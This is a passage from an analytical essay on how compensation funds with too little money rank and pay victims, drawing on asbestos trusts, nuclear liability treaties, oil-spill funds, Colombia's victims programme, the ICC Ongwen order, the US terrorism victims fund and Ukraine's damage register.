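Some of the first group would die before the second payment. During the Manville freeze, the Bangor Daily News reported that many asbestos victims had died before receiving anything. A reserve withholds money from people known to be ill and keeps it for people who may never appear. It can also last much longer than the reserve after an oil spill. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, a dollar that a trust releases after thirty years is worth about 41 cents today, so an oversized reserve is close to a permanent cut for the earliest victims.

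This objection is much weaker for cancer than for mild conditions. Nobody can name the people who will develop mesothelioma in ten years, but by 2001 the Manville trust's experts could predict the number of cancers fairly well. Those people will almost certainly appear, and without a reserve they might get nothing from the trust and could not sue the company either. The number of claims for mild conditions is harder to predict because it depends heavily on screening and the rules of proof. A trust can reduce that uncertainty by tightening its medical criteria, as Manville did, and then hold back less from people with cancer.

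Faster payment helps the dying without using up much of the reserve. Many asbestos trusts move people up the queue if their illness has left them in urgent financial need, though often only if they have cancer or severe asbestosis. The National Gypsum trust treats every living person with mesothelioma as a hardship case. The September 11th fund applied the smaller cut of 50 per cent to claims it had approved for expedited review, even if they arrived after 1 February. It also kept some money to raise awards for extremely severe conditions.

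At most asbestos trusts, though, moving up the queue changes only the date of payment. A dying man with a 100,000-dollar award from the Celotex trust gets 7,000 dollars however soon he is paid. A trust could pay dying people in full, but everyone else would get less. In the example, suppose that 100 people in each group are dying and the fund pays them their whole award. Everyone else's share falls from 57.3 to 52.6 per cent, so each of them loses about 4,700 dollars, while each dying person gains 42,700. This looks like a reasonable exchange while few people qualify, but if half of each group qualified, the rest would get less than 15 per cent.

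## Which claims does the law put first, and which last?

The UN Compensation Commission chose its order of payment after the war that caused the losses, but some treaties and statutes set the order in advance. Many of these put claims for death and injury ahead of claims for property damage, and some put governments and insurers last.

### Death and injury before property

Nuclear law has the plainest rule. The Vienna Convention of 1963 makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident but lets the plant's home country cap the amount. Governments amended it in 1997, and the new text is in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1998). If the damage exceeds the cap, or is likely to, the amended convention gives priority to "claims in respect of loss of life or personal injury". Only a rule about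 late claims limits this priority, so these claims can use up all the money.

For an ordinary plant, the cap must be at least 300 million special drawing rights, half of which may come from public money. The amendment took effect in October 2003 and has 17 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *1997 Vienna Protocol*. The United States, France, Japan, Canada and South Korea have not joined it. No other nuclear treaty ranks injury first, according to the agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026).

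The HNS Convention (2010) has a weaker version of the rule for hazardous and noxious substances carried by sea, such as liquefied gas. The shipowner or its insurer pays first, and a fund financed by companies that receive such cargo pays the rest, up to 250 million special drawing rights in all. Death and injury claims are paid first, up to two-thirds of that total, or about 167 million. Any death or injury claims beyond that amount share the remaining money pro rata with all other claims. The convention had not taken effect by early 2025.

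The table compares four rules for an accident with 300 million to pay 240 million in injury awards and 360 million in property awards.

| Rule | Where it applies | Injury awards receive | Property awards receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | Finland, Sweden | 120 million (50%) | 180 million (50%) |
| Full priority for injury | 1997 Vienna amendment | 240 million (100%) | 60 million (17%) |
| Priority up to two-thirds, then pro rata | HNS Convention, Netherlands | 210 million (88%) | 90 million (25%) |
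| Two-thirds for injury, one-third for other damage | Slovenia | 200 million (83%) | 100 million (28%) |

The two-thirds limit matters more as injuries increase. If injury awards came to 300 million, a farmer with contaminated land would receive nothing under full priority, but about 22 per cent of his claim under the HNS rule.

A 1976 treaty, reprinted in Bashariyat's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*, also lets shipowners limit what they owe for other accidents. The treaty sets one sum aside for death and injury and another for everything else. If the first sum is too small, the unpaid injury claims "rank rateably" with the property claims, which means they share the second sum in proportion to the amounts owed. Suppose the sums are 20 million and 10 million, and a collision leads to 26 million in injury awards and 14 million in property awards. The injured get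 the first 20 million. The 6 million they are still owed and the 14 million in property awards share the other 10 million, so half of each is paid. The injured receive 23 million in total (88 per cent) and the property owners 7 million (50 per cent).

That treaty also lets a country put damage to harbour works, waterways and navigation aids ahead of other property claims. Public bodies own many of these, so a government could use the rule to be paid before the owner of a sunken fishing boat.

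National nuclear laws vary more than the treaties do. In France, injured people first get compensation modelled on the rules for workplace accidents. The remaining money is then divided pro rata between whatever they are still owed and property claims. Poland reserves only 10 per cent of the operator's insurance for death and injury when an accident has also damaged property or the environment. In Norway, a minister can decide whether to put injury claims first.

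In Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, the government or parliament decides the order after an accident. Canada's government could decide that some kinds of damage will get nothing. Waiting until after the accident means the order can fit the actual losses, which nobody can predict well. But victims have to wait for the decision, and well-organised groups have time to lobby for a better place.

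### Injuries that appear late

Radiation can cause cancer that appears decades later. Under the 1997 Vienna amendment, people have up to thirty years to sue over a death or injury and ten years for other damage. But a claim brought after the tenth year must not reduce what anyone who sued within the first ten years can receive.

Suppose the claims from the first ten years, mostly for land and lost business, come to 290 million of a 300 million cap. A hundred people then develop cancer and are each awarded 400,000. They share the last 10 million and get 25 per cent of their awards, while the earlier claimants are paid in full. The treaty's priority for injury claims therefore gives the least protection to people with the illnesses most typical of a nuclear accident.

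Spain has an earlier cut-off, three years after the accident. Its law ranks claims on up to 1.5 billion euros in four classes. Death and injury come first, then environmental repair and preventive measures, then property damage and lost income. Claims filed after the cut-off go into the fourth class, whatever the harm, so a person who learns of a leukaemia in the fourth year ranks behind a hotel that lost a summer's bookings.

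Slovakia divides the money by filing date alone. Half goes to claims filed in the first six months, 30 per cent to those filed in the next eighteen, and 20 per cent to those filed from then until the end of the tenth year. Unspent money carries forward to later periods but not back to earlier ones. If a fund holds 300 million, 400 million in claims from the first six months would share 150 million and be paid at 37.5 per cent, while 50 million in claims from the third year could be paid in full from the 60 million reserved for the last period. The rule protects people who fall ill within ten years, but it lets a company gain by waiting to file.

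The Dutch rule is closer to an asbestos trust's reserve. If the other funds run out, the Dutch state adds up to 3.2 billion euros, and at least 10 per cent of that money is reserved for people who file injury claims after the tenth year. Unlike the Slovak rule, the Dutch rule reserves this money for injured people only, so a company gains nothing by waiting.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has no fixed ranking for nuclear claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves the division of funds to a federal court, which must approve a plan before most of the money is paid.

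The money comes from two layers of insurance. Each site with a large reactor carries 500 million dollars of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to 158 million dollars per reactor. Together the layers provide about 15.5 billion dollars, or 16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer, and total liability for an accident at one of them is capped at 560 million dollars.

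Subsection (o) of the statute, which OpenJurist reprints as *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, contains the rules for dividing the money once the court finds that claims may exceed the limit on liability. From then on, insurers and other payers may pay out no more than 15 per cent of the limit, about 2.4 billion dollars, without the court's approval. The court may allow more only if it has approved a distribution plan or finds that the payments are unlikely to interfere with one.

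The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, must propose a plan, and anyone with an interest in the case may propose another. A plan must allocate money to personal injury, property damage and "possible latent injury claims which may not be discovered until a later time". It must also set priorities between claimants and classes of claims where these are necessary for a fair division. The judge can change the plan or adopt a different one, set each claimant's share, halt payments and court judgments, and allow partial payments before the total is known.

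Without the 15 per cent limit on early payments, early claimants could take everything, in the kind of race that emptied the Manville trust. Suppose awards eventually reach 48.9 billion dollars, three times the 16.3 billion available, so that everyone's fair share is 33 per cent of their award. Even if early claimants were paid in full with the 2.4 billion dollars that the 15 per cent limit allows, the rest would still get about 30 per cent.

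People who have to leave their homes can get help before any plan exists. The Act allows emergency payments without requiring claimants to sign a release giving up further claims, and any such payment counts towards the final award. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They asked families to return any unspent money, and some did. The insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families.

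How a court would use its power over latent injuries is harder to predict. It could hold money back for future cancers, leaving less for people already ill, or pay more now and rely on Congress later. Mondaq's *Latent Effects Compensation Under the Price-Anderson Act* describes an "intermediate" approach, recommended by one commission, that includes a registry of potential claimants drawn up at the time of the accident. A registry would help a court estimate how many people might fall ill. It would also preserve evidence of where they were, which they would struggle to find thirty years later.

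Money could also arrive slowly. The owners pay no more than 24.7 million dollars per reactor a year, or about 2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress to advance the money, and the owners' later payments would repay it.

For losses above the limit, the statute commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" for full and prompt compensation. The President has 90 days after the court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. But the statute does not specify a source of funds, and no Congress can force a later one to spend. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public, while the American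 limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be 47.8 billion.

No American reactor accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. Three Mile Island, the largest, cost about $71 million, including legal costs. The distribution rules have therefore never been used to divide a real shortfall between sick people and ruined businesses, though they look well designed.

### Governments and insurers behind the victims

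American federal criminal law ranks victims by who they are, with the federal government last. A federal court that orders restitution must set it at each victim's full loss, even if the offender is poor. When the government is one of the victims, the U.S. Code's *Procedure for issuance and enforcement of order of restitution* requires that "all other victims receive full restitution before the United States receives any restitution".

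An insurer that has paid a victim can claim the money in the victim's place, a right called subrogation. Under the same statute, the insurer gets nothing until the victims have received everything the order gives them. Read literally, the statute puts insurers behind the government too, since the government can be a victim.

Suppose a fraudster has 100,000 dollars left. One victim lost 80,000 dollars and had no insurance. Another also lost 80,000 dollars, but an insurer paid 60,000 of it. The government lost 100,000 dollars.

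| Claimant | Still owed (dollars) | Under the restitution rule | Pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured victim | 80,000 | 80,000 | 30,800 |
| Insured victim | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,700 |
| Insurer | 60,000 | 0 | 23,100 |
| United States | 100,000 | 0 | 38,500 |

Giving priority to injury claims can help insurers more than victims if the law has no rule on subrogation. When a health insurer pays a radiation patient's hospital bills and then claims in the patient's place (subrogation), its claim is still for a personal injury. The 1997 Vienna amendment allows such claims and does not rank them separately, so on its face the insurer could be paid before a family that has lost its home. Slovenia avoids this by treating the claims of health and social insurers as "other damage", so they do not draw on the two-thirds reserved for injured people.

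The War Claims Act took a different approach to Americans' losses in the Second World War. Most of its programmes drew their money from German and Japanese assets that the United States had seized, according to the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, the agency that decided the claims. The payment order for war damage, which Congress passed in 1962 and amended in 1970, is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*:

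1. The Treasury pays some awards in full, including those for civilian passengers killed at sea. It then does the same for small businesses and for charities and similar non-profit organisations.
2. Everyone else gets equal payments of up to 10,000 dollars.
3. Individuals and companies with a balance still unpaid get further equal payments of up to 35,000 dollars.
4. The remaining money covers the same percentage of every unpaid balance.

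Suppose the last step pays 40 per cent. Someone who lost a house worth 40,000 dollars is paid in full after the third step. A large company with an award of 1 million dollars gets 45,000 and then 40 per cent of the other 955,000, for a total of 427,000. A family that lost 200,000 dollars of property gets only 107,000, while a small firm with the same award is paid in full. Congress evidently cared about small businesses, but it is hard to see why they should come before households.

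The Act counts all awards to one claimant as a single award, so nobody can collect the equal payments several times by filing several claims. Claimants who are paid only in part can still pursue the foreign government for the rest. Insurers fared better than under the restitution statute. Those that had lost money on war-risk policies for ships could also claim, according to the 1962 text on govinfo, and the payment order ranked them equally with other large claimants.

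The programme made 7,039 awards worth 334.8 million dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *Table of Completed Programs*. Several other American programmes used a simpler mixture, paying the first 1,000 dollars of each award and then a percentage of the rest. That percentage was 9.7 for claims against the Soviet Union, so a person with a 2,000-dollar award got about 55 per cent of it, and a company with a million-dollar award got about 10 per cent.

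### Standing last after an oil spill

The 1992 Fund must pay every claimant the same percentage, so a government that wants others to get more has to let them be paid before it. France did this after the *Erika* spill. A firmer estimate of the total claims also helped the Fund reach full payment.

The *Hebei Spirit* spill is a clearer example of the value of such a promise. In December 2007, a barge carrying a crane hit the tanker off South Korea, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. According to IOPC Funds (2019), the insurer and the Fund could pay at most 321.6 billion won between them. About 128,000 individuals claimed for losses, most of them from the fishing industry, according to Interspill's *Current IOPC Fund Issues*. In June 2008, the Korean government decided that central and local government would be paid last for their clean-up and other costs.

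Because the Fund could not tell how large the total would be, it held payments at 35 per cent for a time, which allowed for about 919 billion won in awards. By August 2012 the claims ranked last had grown to 603.5 billion won (IOPC Funds, 2019). A Korean court later accepted much less, setting residents' losses at 520.6 billion won and the government's at 217.9 billion (IOPC Funds, 2014). Both the Fund and the claimants appealed.

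On the court's figures, a pro rata division among everyone would have paid

321.6 / (520.6 + 217.9) ≈ 44 per cent

With the government last, the residents' share rises to

321.6 / 520.6 ≈ 62 per cent

The promise was therefore worth about 95 billion won to the residents, and the government would have received nothing for its own costs. The Fund was more cautious and was paying 50 per cent in 2016.

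But for many residents, the promise may have made little difference to the final amount. Under a special law of March 2008, the government would pay whatever part of a claim the Fund had accepted but not paid, according to Fujita (2018). If the Fund and the court had agreed on the amounts, the government would have spent a net 199 billion won on these claims either way. It would have paid residents a top-up of 199 billion if it stood last, or received 95 billion from the Fund and paid residents 294 billion if it took its pro rata share. Standing last matters much more in a country that does not top up payments, because the victims keep the whole gain.

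It also does nothing for someone whose claim fails. *Study finds wide gap in compensation from '07 South Korean oil spill* (2014) reports that Dohyeong Kim and colleagues found only 11 per cent of residents' claims had been approved. Many people in fishing villages probably lost more because of the Fund's standards of proof than because of its limit on compensation.

### Arguments against putting them last

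When a government or an insurer goes unpaid, its taxpayers or customers bear the loss. Some of them are poor, but each loses very little. The 95 billion won that the Korean government would have given up comes to about 1,900 won for each of the country's roughly 50 million people, or a little over one pound at the 2016 exchange rate. Divided among the 128,000 claimants, it averages about 740,000 won each, or more than 400 pounds.

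This reply works less well for small public bodies. Local authorities were among the claimants ranked last in Korea, and a fishing town that has spent its budget on cleaning beaches may be as short of money as its residents. The national government can solve this by repaying the town. If it won't, the town has a reasonable case for sharing the fund pro rata with other claimants.

A more serious worry is that the rule discourages early help. A state that pays victims in the first month and is then ranked last for repayment may wait for the fund to act next time. The American restitution rule has this weakness because it places anyone who compensated a victim behind the victims, whether the money came from "insurance or any other source", which could include a charity.

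The Korean government ranked last for its own costs, but it kept the claims it had taken over from the victims it paid. By 2016 the Fund had paid it 33.4 billion won on 22,390 such claims, at the same 50 per cent rate as other claimants, according to IOPC Funds (2016). That is an average of about 3 million won of accepted losses per claim, so these were mostly small sums that people had received early. Final payments went to the ship's insurer and the government when the case was closing, about twelve years after the spill, according to TradeWinds.

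Under this solution, each won that the Fund repays for early relief is unavailable to victims who have had none. Some governments would help even without the prospect of repayment. Korea passed its relief law three months before it decided to put its own claims last, and Spain compensated most victims of the *Prestige* spill when the Fund was paying only 15 per cent. Both could afford to do so, but a poorer government might have to borrow, and might provide relief only if its claims ranked equally with those of victims.

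Paying insurers last looks fair because they set their premiums in advance and are paid to bear exactly this kind of loss. Insurers can reply that their premiums also assume they will recover something from whoever caused the damage. If the law takes that recovery away, customers would pay more, and people who bought insurance would be helping those who chose not to.

Putting insurers last probably adds little to the cost of insurance against rare disasters. Suppose a house worth 200,000 dollars has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of being destroyed in such a disaster, and the insurer would otherwise expect to recover 40 per cent of its payout. Losing that recovery adds about 8 dollars a year to the cost of insuring the house. Few people would drop their insurance over 8 dollars, or because a fund might one day pay them a fraction of their loss. But insurers can account for the lost recovery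 only if the rule exists before they set their prices. A government that moved insurers to the back of the queue after a disaster would be taking money they had reasonably counted on.

After a reactor accident in the United States, home insurers would have almost nothing to claim, because property policies there exclude nuclear accidents. Health insurers, however, could face large bills for cancer treatment. The Price-Anderson Act does not rank their claims against those of patients, so the court would have to do so in its distribution plan.

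## How are individual victims ranked against each other?

Even when governments and insurers are paid last, the injured, the bereaved and people who have lost their homes must share the money. Colombia ranks victims by need. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has ordered the same payment for every victim of one Ugandan commander. An American fund for victims of terrorism caps the amount it counts for each person and family, and splits its money between two groups. Ukraine's scheme has been taking claims for more than two years but has not decided who will be paid first.

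| Programme | Victims | Money | Who comes first | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's Victims Unit | About 10 million registered | A yearly budget | Older, seriously ill and disabled people, then those with the highest scores | The unit beat its compensation target in 2025, but some people wait without a date |
| Ongwen case at the ICC | About 49,800 | 52.4 million euros ordered | The most vulnerable, though everyone gets the same 750 euros | The order became final in April 2025 |
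| US terrorism fund | Nearly 22,000 | 10.4 billion dollars paid out in ten years | Nobody, but two unequal groups get half the money each | September 11th claimants have 7.4 per cent of their awards, the others 15.1 |
| Ukraine | 195,000 claims by the end of September 2026 | None | Undecided | No payments |

### Scoring people by need

Colombia's official register lists about 10 million victims of decades of war between the government, guerrillas and paramilitary groups. Many of them can get a fixed sum from the state without suing. The family of someone killed in the war can get up to 40 times the monthly minimum wage. The Victims Unit, the agency in charge, pays these sums from a yearly budget that cannot cover everyone at once.

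People aged 68 or over, people with serious illnesses and people with disabilities can take a priority route. The Unidad para las Víctimas ranks everyone else by a score, using the method in its *Manual operativo del método técnico de priorización* (2024). The score depends on a person's background and economic situation, the harm they suffered, and how far they have got in the wider reparation programme. Each year the unit pays the highest scorers until the money runs out. It scores the rest again the following year, without carrying over their old scores.

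Under this method, people gain nothing by having waited longer. Let N be the number of people ahead of someone in the queue, m the number the agency can pay each year, and h the number of newcomers each year who score higher. The wait in years is roughly

N / (m − h)

If a fund can pay 1,000 victims a year and 10,000 are ahead of someone in the queue, that person waits ten years, provided nobody new joins ahead of them. If 600 people with higher scores join each year, the wait grows to 25 years. If 1,000 join each year, the person never reaches the front.

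People already in the queue can also overtake others, because anyone who turns 68 or falls seriously ill can move to the priority route. A healthy 40-year-old with a low score might have to wait 28 years, until they turn 68.

An agency can prevent endless waits by reserving some payments for those who have waited longest. If it reserved 200 of the 1,000 yearly payments for them, the last of the 10,000 would wait at most 50 years, however many higher-scoring people joined. That is still a very long time, and each year 200 people with greater needs would have to wait longer.

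Unidad para las Víctimas' *Informe de Rendicion de Cuentas Vigencia 2025* (2026) reports that the unit spent 98 per cent of its budget in 2025 and exceeded its target for these payments. Unspent money therefore does not explain the queue. A better formula would change who waits, but shortening the whole queue would require a bigger budget.

Victims have gone to court over not knowing when they will be paid. In a 2022 case published by Colombia's judiciary, a woman had waited 19 months since the unit approved her payment. She asked for an exact or probable date and not to be scored again. In 2025 the Constitutional Court heard the case of a mother whose son was murdered by paramilitaries in November 2000. Another court had already ordered compensation for her, but she did not know when it would come. The Constitutional Court told the unit to give her a clear answer, including her place on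 the priority list and an approximate payment date.

This is a reasonable request, but the scoring method makes it hard to meet for the people it covers, because someone's place next year depends on the scores of people who have not applied yet. The unit could at least publish the lowest score it paid each year, so that people could see how close they were to being paid.

### The same sum for every victim

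Dominic Ongwen was a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in northern Uganda. The ICC convicted him in 2021 of 61 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed between July 2002 and December 2005, according to its *Summary of the Reparations Order of 28 February 2024* (2024). The order made him liable for 52,429,000 euros, the largest sum the court has set for reparations.

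Most of the 52.4 million euros awarded in the Ongwen case would go to victims in equal payments. The judges estimated that there were 49,772 victims and awarded each of them 750 euros, or 37.3 million euros in all, according to *Dominic Ongwen (third-party intervention)* by REDRESS, a human rights organisation that made submissions in the case. The remaining 15.1 million euros, about 300 euros per victim, is for rehabilitation programmes and other measures for whole communities.

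The most vulnerable victims are paid first. Each victim is due the same 750 euros, so rank affects only when they receive it. The judges thought that community programmes suited the harm best, but they put the individual payments ahead of those programmes because victims wanted something for themselves, according to REDRESS's *ICC’s Largest Ever Reparation Order Paves the Way for Reparations for Victims*.

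Equal payments look unfair to those who suffered most, because someone whose belongings the rebels looted gets as much as a woman they held captive for years. The court says the 750 euros is symbolic and does not measure anyone's loss, and the sum is indeed far too small to reflect years in captivity.

Paying each victim the same sum also saves a lot of money. If officials spent 100 euros assessing the harm to each victim, the assessments would cost about 5 million euros, enough for more than 6,600 payments. Officials still have to check that each person is a victim of these crimes, but they do not have to compare one victim's suffering with another's. They need to look more closely only at people who ask to be paid early.

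Five judges unanimously rejected Ongwen's appeal on 7 April 2025, according to FIDH's *Dominic Ongwen’s Appeal Rejected* (2025). The reparations order is now final, but he has no money to pay it. The court's Trust Fund for Victims is responsible for delivering the reparations, and it relies largely on voluntary contributions from governments.

Each victim is due the same sum, but the order of payment matters while donations fall short. Suppose the Trust Fund had 5 million euros for the individual payments. It could pay 750 euros to about 6,700 of the most vulnerable people and ask the other 43,000 to wait. Or it could send everyone 100 euros, but finding and paying people in remote villages would use up much of the money, and the Fund would have to do it all again when more arrived. Paying the most vulnerable in full first is the better choice here. But if donors lose interest after the first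 few million, most victims will get nothing, two decades after the crimes.

### Ceilings per person and family

The US Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund compensates people who have won damages in American courts against countries such as Iran and North Korea, which rarely pay. Americans held hostage in Tehran from 1979 to 1981 can also claim. Congress set up the fund in 2015 with $1.025 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas had paid for breaking sanctions. Since then, most of the money for its regular rounds of payments has come from fines and forfeitures in similar cases.

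The fund counts no more than 20 million dollars for one person or 35 million for a family, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025). The family limit is 20 million for relatives who were neither spouses nor dependants of a person killed on September 11th, which includes most parents and siblings. Former hostages have a fixed award of 10,000 dollars for each day in captivity.

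These ceilings limit how much of each award the fund counts, and each round pays a percentage of the counted amount. Suppose a court gave one victim 5 million dollars and another 50 million. The fund counts all of the first award but only 20 million of the second. In a round that pays 5.2 per cent, the first victim gets 260,000 dollars and the second gets 1.04 million instead of 2.6 million. The ceilings shift money from the largest awards to all the others.

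The family ceiling is harder to defend. Suppose four members of a family each won 15 million dollars, or 60 million together. If the fund reduces their awards in proportion to fit the ceiling of 35 million, it counts 8.75 million for each of them. It would count the full 15 million for a victim's only surviving relative with the same award. Each of the four loses more than 40 per cent of the award because their relatives also won awards. The ceiling stops a few large families from taking much of the money, but a lower ceiling per person would do this without treating people differently for having relatives.

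### Equal halves for unequal groups

In the first two rounds, every eligible claimant received the same percentage of their counted award. The fund excluded people who had received money from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, mainly the spouses and children of those killed. A 2019 law admitted them and changed how the money is divided. Since the third round, half has gone to September 11th claimants and half to everyone else. The table shows four of the six rounds.

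| Round | September 11th claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| First (2017) | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Second (2019) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Third (2020) | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Sixth (2026) | 1.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages come from *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* (Graue, Mears and Milner, 2026). The economists did the analysis unpaid for three September 11th widows, using government figures.

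The fund gives half its money to September 11th claimants and half to other claimants, although the September 11th group has much larger awards in total. The sixth round distributed 2.825 billion dollars to nearly 22,000 people, the fund's largest payment yet, according to the Justice Department (2026). Counted awards came to 86.3 billion dollars for September 11th claimants and 26.9 billion for the others. On an award of 1 million dollars, a September 11th widow therefore got about 16,000 dollars, and the widow of a Marine killed in Beirut in 1983 got about 52,000. A single pool would have paid each of them 2.5 per cent, or 25,000 dollars.

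Graue and colleagues estimate that the split has cost September 11th claimants 1.5 billion dollars, an average of more than 100,000 dollars each. Their arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear whether the split is unfair. Based on the percentages in the table, a single pool would have paid everyone about 1.4 per cent in the third round. People who had been in the fund from the start would have received that instead of 5.8 per cent, because Congress had let in a much larger group. Many of the newcomers had already received money from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund.

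This is a good reason to protect the smaller group from a sudden loss, but not to give it half of the money permanently. Every time the larger group grows, each of its members gets less, while the smaller group is unaffected. Congress could have limited the protection to people already in the fund in 2019, or phased it out over several rounds.

### Catching up

In 2022 Congress provided about 2.7 billion dollars to make up for the first two rounds of payments, which had shut out September 11th spouses, children and others. These victims received 5.9 per cent of their awards in 2023. The widows' economists object that someone who joined at the start had received 17.9 per cent (13.7 per cent and then 4.2). The difference is 120,000 dollars on an award of 1 million dollars, and more than 5 billion across the whole group.

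The lower figure came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress. The GAO used a weighted average of what September 11th claimants had received in the two rounds, and many of them had joined too late for the first. This treats the excluded families like the average claimant, whereas the economists' method treats them like those who fared best. The economists have a point, because the law kept these families out, and without that ban some of them would have joined in time for the first round.

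Another dispute concerned payments to victims of the bombings of the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983 and the Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia in 1996. Congress reserved $3 billion for catch-up payments to these victims. In 2024 the GAO found they were due $614 million. It thought some people already in the fund might be due another $116 million. The Justice Department disagreed, and pointed out that many of these people had already recovered at least 30 per cent of their damages.

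The reserve was far larger than necessary, and the unused money helped pay for the sixth round in 2026. Until then, more than $2 billion went unspent while the fund owed over $100 billion.

If a victim has already received 30 per cent or more of their damages from other sources, such as life insurance or a pension, the fund pays them nothing until all the other victims have reached 30 per cent. Money from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund does not count towards this limit.

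The rule makes sense as a way to help those with the least first, but in practice it shuts people out. Graue and colleagues calculate that September 11th claimants will have received less than 15 per cent of their awards when the fund closes in 2039, if it keeps receiving about 1 billion dollars a year and nobody else joins. On that forecast, the claimants who are paid first will never reach 30 per cent, so the law will probably prevent a widow whose husband had good life insurance from ever getting her turn.

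The forecast could easily be too optimistic for those already in the fund. More than 1,300 people joined in the year before the sixth round, and each new court judgment reduces everyone else's share. Even if no one else joined, paying September 11th claimants in full would take well over a century.

### Ukraine's undecided order

The Register of Damage for Ukraine opened its claim categories in stages, but not in order of need. Owners of damaged or destroyed homes could file from April 2024. Families of the dead could file only from January 2025, according to the President of Ukraine (2025). People who had fled abroad could file from 23 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe opens Register of Damage to Ukrainians* (2026).

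Companies and the Ukrainian state could file their first claims in April 2026, according to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* (2026). The Register of Damage for Ukraine opened the categories for people who had lost access to healthcare or education more than four months later, on 8 September. The last three categories, all for the state, opened on 30 September.

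Housing claims probably came first because damage to a home is easier to document than most other harm. A home has an address and an owner, and photographs can show the damage. Starting with such claims is a sensible way to test a new system, but it meant that a person who became dangerously ill because the local hospital had been destroyed had to wait more than two years longer to file than someone with a damaged flat.

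People who start filing late need not be paid late, as long as the future claims commission does not decide claims in the order they arrived. But a late start makes evidence harder to find and affects which claims are ready for a decision. When the register passed 45,000 recorded claims, all of them concerned deaths, missing relatives or damaged buildings, according to the Register of Damage for Ukraine's *11th Board Meeting*. Displaced people had been able to file for about a year by then, but none of the recorded claims was theirs.

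By the end of September 2026, people had filed 195,000 claims and the register had recorded more than 65,000, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Міжнародний реєстр збитків відкрив усі 43 категорії заяв* (2026). The register may eventually receive between 5 and 10 million claims, according to an estimate in Ukrinform's *Register of Damage prepares to accept up to 10 million claims*. From April to September, the register recorded about 4,000 a month. At that pace, recording 5 million would take about a century, so the register and the commission will have to process most claims in bulk, as the UN Compensation Commission did with its smallest claims.

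The convention for the claims commission opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. By 1 October 2026, 40 states and the European Union had signed it, but only ten had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). About ten more countries had told Ukraine that they would ratify soon, which would bring the total to about 20 of the 25 required. Ukrinform reported that Germany's parliament approved the convention in October.

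The commission's council of nine to fifteen members will set the order of review. If the members cannot agree, a two-thirds majority decides, and the assembly of all members must approve the result. Ukraine may have a vote on this, because the Council of Europe's text bars it from voting in the council on evidence, the valuation of damage and individual awards, but not on the order of priority.

Ukraine's government will also be one of the largest claimants. It could use its vote to put its citizens first, as South Korea did after the *Hebei Spirit* spill by placing its own claims last, or to have its claims for bridges and power stations paid sooner. It could not set the order alone, and a government that needs money to rebuild hospitals has a serious case for early payment. But it would be safer to settle the order before anyone knows how much each side stands to gain.

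The awards have no secured funding, and the convention leaves the use of frozen Russian assets to other negotiations. The EU has promised 1 million euros, but only towards setting up the commission.

Russia could join the convention if it accepted responsibility and agreed to pay either the awards or "some other amount agreed to by Ukraine". A peace deal could therefore create a permanent shortfall. If the commission awarded 400 billion dollars and Ukraine settled for 100 billion, three-quarters of the awards would go unpaid, and the convention has no rule for dividing the 100 billion.

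Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, says people expect "at least a first real payment" and will not trust the system more until they see one. A small equal payment to the bereaved and the seriously injured would still need money, but it would not need a complete ranking of victims.

### The costs of proving need

Proving need costs money, and victims often have to pay it themselves. Age is the cheapest to prove, since most people have a document that shows it, and nobody can change their age. Illness and disability require a doctor's certificate, which is hardest to get for people who live far from a hospital or cannot afford the journey. Some of the sickest victims may therefore miss out on priority meant for the sick.

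Claimants to the American fund do not have to show need, but most had to win a case in a federal court before they could apply. Their lawyers may take up to 25 per cent of each payment, or 15 per cent for September 11th claims. The Beirut widow received 52,000 dollars in the sixth round, so her lawyer's fee could be as much as 13,000 dollars.

The GAO identified 274 victims of the Beirut and Khobar bombings who had not applied, and suggested that Congress consider changing the law to help them. Officials can find such people by name in a fund with fewer than 22,000 claimants, but Colombia's unit, with 10 million people on its register, would struggle to do so.

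A ranking also gives people a reason to change their circumstances, or how they describe them. If poverty raises a victim's score and the agency recalculates it every year, a victim who finds a steady job can fall behind a neighbour who does not. Freezing the score at application would remove this penalty, but it would also leave out people who became ill while they waited. A better rule would let a score rise but never fall. People would then have no reason to put off a job or hide income, though some who no longer needed priority would keep it.

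Sharp limits also create problems by separating victims whose losses are almost equally covered. Under the American rule, a victim who has recovered 29 per cent of the damages elsewhere can apply for a partial payment, while one who has recovered 30 per cent is placed behind the other claimants. Victims might well argue over whether a particular benefit counts, though few people would turn down life insurance because of the rule. Reducing payments gradually as other income rises would give them less to argue about, but it would make the calculation more complicated for every claimant.

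## What justifies paying some victims before others?

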